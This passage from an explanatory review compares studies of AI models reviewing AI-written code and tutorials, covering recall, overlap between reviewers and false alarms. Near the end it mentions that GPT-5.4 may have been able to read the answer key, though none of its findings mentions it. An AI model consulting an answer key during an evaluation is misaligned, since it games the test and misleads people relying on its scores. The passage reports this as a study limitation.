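On code, Claude's fresh-session review scored highest because it was more precise (46.9%, against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors, 40.0% against 36.7%, so a team that mainly fears missed bugs would have little reason to prefer Claude. Claude's lead may be due to chance, since there were only ten code items and no uncertainty range is given, though Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand its patterns better. The result for tutorials is more consistent, since all six kinds of review by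 other models beat all four by Claude.

### Two reviews together

In the runs behind the headline result, both models saw only the item. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in fresh sessions, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%.

The independence formula predicts more. With recalls of 56 ÷ 150 = 0.373 and 64 ÷ 150 = 0.427, the pair should find

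0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 0.641

That is 64%, or about 96 errors, 11 more than the pair found. The gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses, consistent with the correlated errors that other studies have found.

Even so, the GPT-5.4 review found 29 errors beyond the 56 that Claude found. Two Claude reviews together found 64, so the second probably found only eight new ones. The mixed pair led the Claude pair by 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 22.

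The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was much smaller. This comparison covers 145 errors, because one GPT-5.4 review failed. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews. For a team using Claude alone, switching to GPT-5.4 might therefore have helped as much as adding a second Claude review. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third model raised the mixed pair's total by only two errors.

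Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, so the advantage over a second Claude review doesn't depend on which runs are chosen.

These totals exclude false alarms. The average precision and recall suggest that GPT-5.4 raised about five false alarms per item and Claude about three. At those rates, the mixed pair would produce about eight per item and two Claude reviews about six, before anyone removes duplicates.

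### How much the findings overlap

Song measures overlap as the number of errors that both reviews find, divided by the number that at least one finds. For the headline pair this is 35 ÷ 85, or 41%. If their errors were independent, they would share about 24 of 96, or 25%. These are averages over items and runs:

| Reviews compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in a fresh session and in the original session | 60% |
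| Two GPT-5.4 sessions | 59% |
| Two fresh Claude sessions | 52% |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Using a different model changed which errors came up, but moving Claude to a new session apparently did not. If a model's blind spots came mainly from the conversation where it wrote the work, the first row should have been much lower.

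However, the differences arise partly because reviewers find different numbers of errors. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 40, their overlap can't exceed 50%, even if the longer list contains every error in the shorter one. Reviewers with different recall will therefore look more different than they are.

Repeated runs of one model can also disagree as much as different models do. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 whole projects for bugs. On average, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 57% of another run's findings, and a run of Muse Spark 1.3 repeated 63%. If the reports are equally long, this is an overlap of 40% to 46% on Song's measure, about the same as between Claude and GPT-5.4. However, the PROBE figures cover all findings, not just known errors.

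In PROBE, Paina and colleagues grouped 2,457 bugs, all later fixed by maintainers, according to how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found them. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that none had. A second model is therefore likely to confirm bugs that the first finds consistently, and unlikely to find any particular bug that the first always misses. If the first model misses many bugs, though, finding 5% of them can still be useful.

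### False alarms from unfamiliar features

A reviewer model from another developer can be wrong about things the author model knows. Song attributed 187 (9%) of the 1,995 false alarms by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to such knowledge gaps. In 136 of these 187, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. Some of the items concern Anthropic's own tools, such as CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for Claude Code, which a model from another company may know little about.

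An author who trusted such a finding would remove something correct. The documentation would settle many of these disputes, but the Gemini reviewers had only the supplied text. The 9% is rough because Song sorted the false alarms with a keyword search and nobody checked the result.

Severity labels aren't a reliable way to filter out false alarms either. The other developers' models labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Claude's labels were more informative, with 54.5% of its correct findings and 28.2% of its false alarms labelled major or critical.

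### Why looking again did worse

Claude's second review in the original session had lower precision and recall than its single review there. Song attributes this to the model adding doubtful findings instead of reconsidering its first assessment.

The prompt may have contributed. It told Claude that something might have been missed and asked it to focus on parts it had not mentioned. The lower recall suggests that the score counts only the second list of findings. If so, a model that followed the instruction would lose credit for errors it had already reported.

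In an earlier experiment with the same 30 items, Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tried second rounds in fresh sessions:

| Review | Recall | False alarms per item | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh session | 52.9% | 5.2 | 37.6% |
| Second session sees the first reviewer's questions and an author's answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Second session sees only the item | 62.0% | 9.7 | 26.3% |

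With the questions and answers, the second round produced about one new correct finding for every nine new false alarms. The reviewer had already reported the easy errors but was still prompted for more, so it supplied weaker findings. In a pilot, some second reviewers also criticised the author's answers instead of the item. These figures contradict Song's October paper, which reports that repeated rounds did not improve recall.

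The last row understates the performance of two pooled independent reviews, because the scoring counts a second report of the same real error against precision. There were 5.6 such repeats per item. Merging them, as a team would in practice, closes roughly two-fifths of the F1 gap with a single review. Repeated reviews can also be used to filter findings. When Song kept only findings that at least two of three fresh sessions had reported, F1 rose slightly, to 39.3%.

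### How firm the figures are

The automatic matching method could change the ranking. A single fresh-session review by Claude scored 28.6% in one of Song's experiments and 37.6% in the other, on the same items. Song attributes the nine-point difference to a matching program better adapted to Korean grammar. The difference is more than twice GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in the October results, which use the older method. The matching program can't be the whole explanation, because the reviews in the higher-scoring experiment also listed about twice as many findings per item (9.3 against 4.5).

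Language may have put Claude at a disadvantage. In the first run, 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean. The program compares keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings in English, but the first run was still Claude's best.

Some of the records are also unreliable. Song excluded 30 reviews by Claude in the original session because 92% of their descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The remaining Claude records contain no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song also excluded 14 failed reviews by the other models. Counting those as reviews with no findings lowers GPT-5.4's best F1 from 32.3% to 31.8%. The mixed pair's advantage doesn't depend on the failed reviews.

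GPT-5.4 ran in an agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory it used, so the model may have been able to read the answer key. None of its findings mentions the key, which is some reassurance. Song disclosed all of these problems, but one person designed, ran and scored the experiment, using Claude to plant the errors and write the analysis scripts. An independent replication would therefore be more useful than further analysis of the same records.

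Because Claude wrote every item, even perfect records couldn't separate the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a better one. Reviewer strength mattered in the contest experiment, where Xiang and colleagues found that Claude's reviews helped Codex and Codex's reviews hurt Claude. Separating the two effects would require several models to write items and each model to review all of them.

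Song also made the comparison using existing error reports by models from early 2024. In those reports, two different models together found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by one model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Eight models on one team's code

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026), a study on the research archive Zenodo, has the advantage of using real code. It covers 18 pieces of a software team's work, a few of which also included design documents. Two to four models reviewed each piece separately, drawn from eight model versions from five companies. The answer key lists 154 confirmed problems.

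Of those problems, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Gemini 3.1 found 15.4% of the problems in the work it had reviewed, while the other models each found between 47% and 64%. The median overlap between models was about 37%, similar to the overlap between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Song's experiment.

Stone found that one company's models covered 33.6% of the problems on average, two companies' models covered 57.1% and all five companies' models covered 100%. The total reaches 100% because the answer key consists almost entirely of problems that the models found. The 33.6% is too low because it counts a company as missing every problem in work that its models never reviewed. Google's share, for instance, is 6 out of 154, although its model reviewed work containing only 39 of the problems. Part of the increase to 57.1% therefore comes from the second company's models reviewing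 work that the first company's didn't, rather than from finding more problems in the same code.

A Claude model also helped draft the answer key, and Claude models were among the reviewers. The study is decent evidence that one review misses problems another model will find. It can't show that a different model is better than a second session of the same one, because the team never ran the same review twice. Stone acknowledges this limitation but still recommends using models from different companies rather than repeating reviews with the same model.

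### More readings and different personas

Repeated reviews can find more bugs, but they also reject more correct code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this on short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed their visible tests. Hidden tests identified 110 faulty programs, and Dong sampled 150 correct ones.

| Reviews | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
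|---|---|---|
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Four by GPT-6 Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Twenty by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

One review by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average, and an eighth review still added about two percentage points. Pooling reviews from three models found more faults but also flagged over a third of the correct programs. Hidden tests are a better way to score reviews than keyword matching, although Dong notes that many of the missed faults concern behaviour that the written task didn't specify.

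In Dong's comparison between companies, which model caught more faulty programs depended on the scoring. Over eight reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 4 of the 110 faulty programs and GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 33. When any finding counted, not just one serious enough to block the program, Claude flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and GPT flagged 34.5%, though Claude also flagged more correct programs (34.0% against 19.3%). The settings made Claude give nearly the same answer every time, so repeating its reviews could add little.

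Giving the same model another persona is a simpler way to get a different perspective. In an August 2026 blog post, clementzach tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on about 400 small Python problems. Each model reviewed its own code and the other's, once as a cautious programmer and once as a creative one. Because each model reviewed both sets of code, the test can partly separate the effect of using a different reviewer from the effect of using a stronger one, which Song's experiment can't do.

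A different model found more of the bugs in a program than the model that wrote it did. By the post's statistical estimates, with the cautious persona, GPT found about 35% of the bugs in Gemini's code and Gemini found 26%. In GPT's code, Gemini found 30% and GPT found 23%. Switching from the cautious to the creative persona helped about half as much as switching models. Neither change had a measurable effect on how many programs were still wrong after the review and any fixes.

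The post is weak evidence on its own. It gives overall recall as 12.1%, but its statistical model implies about 30%, and it calls the persona effect substantial in one place and too small to measure in another. It also doesn't compare how often each arrangement rejected correct code, so the models may have been more likely to reject each other's code whether or not it was correct, as the OpenAI reviewers were in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.
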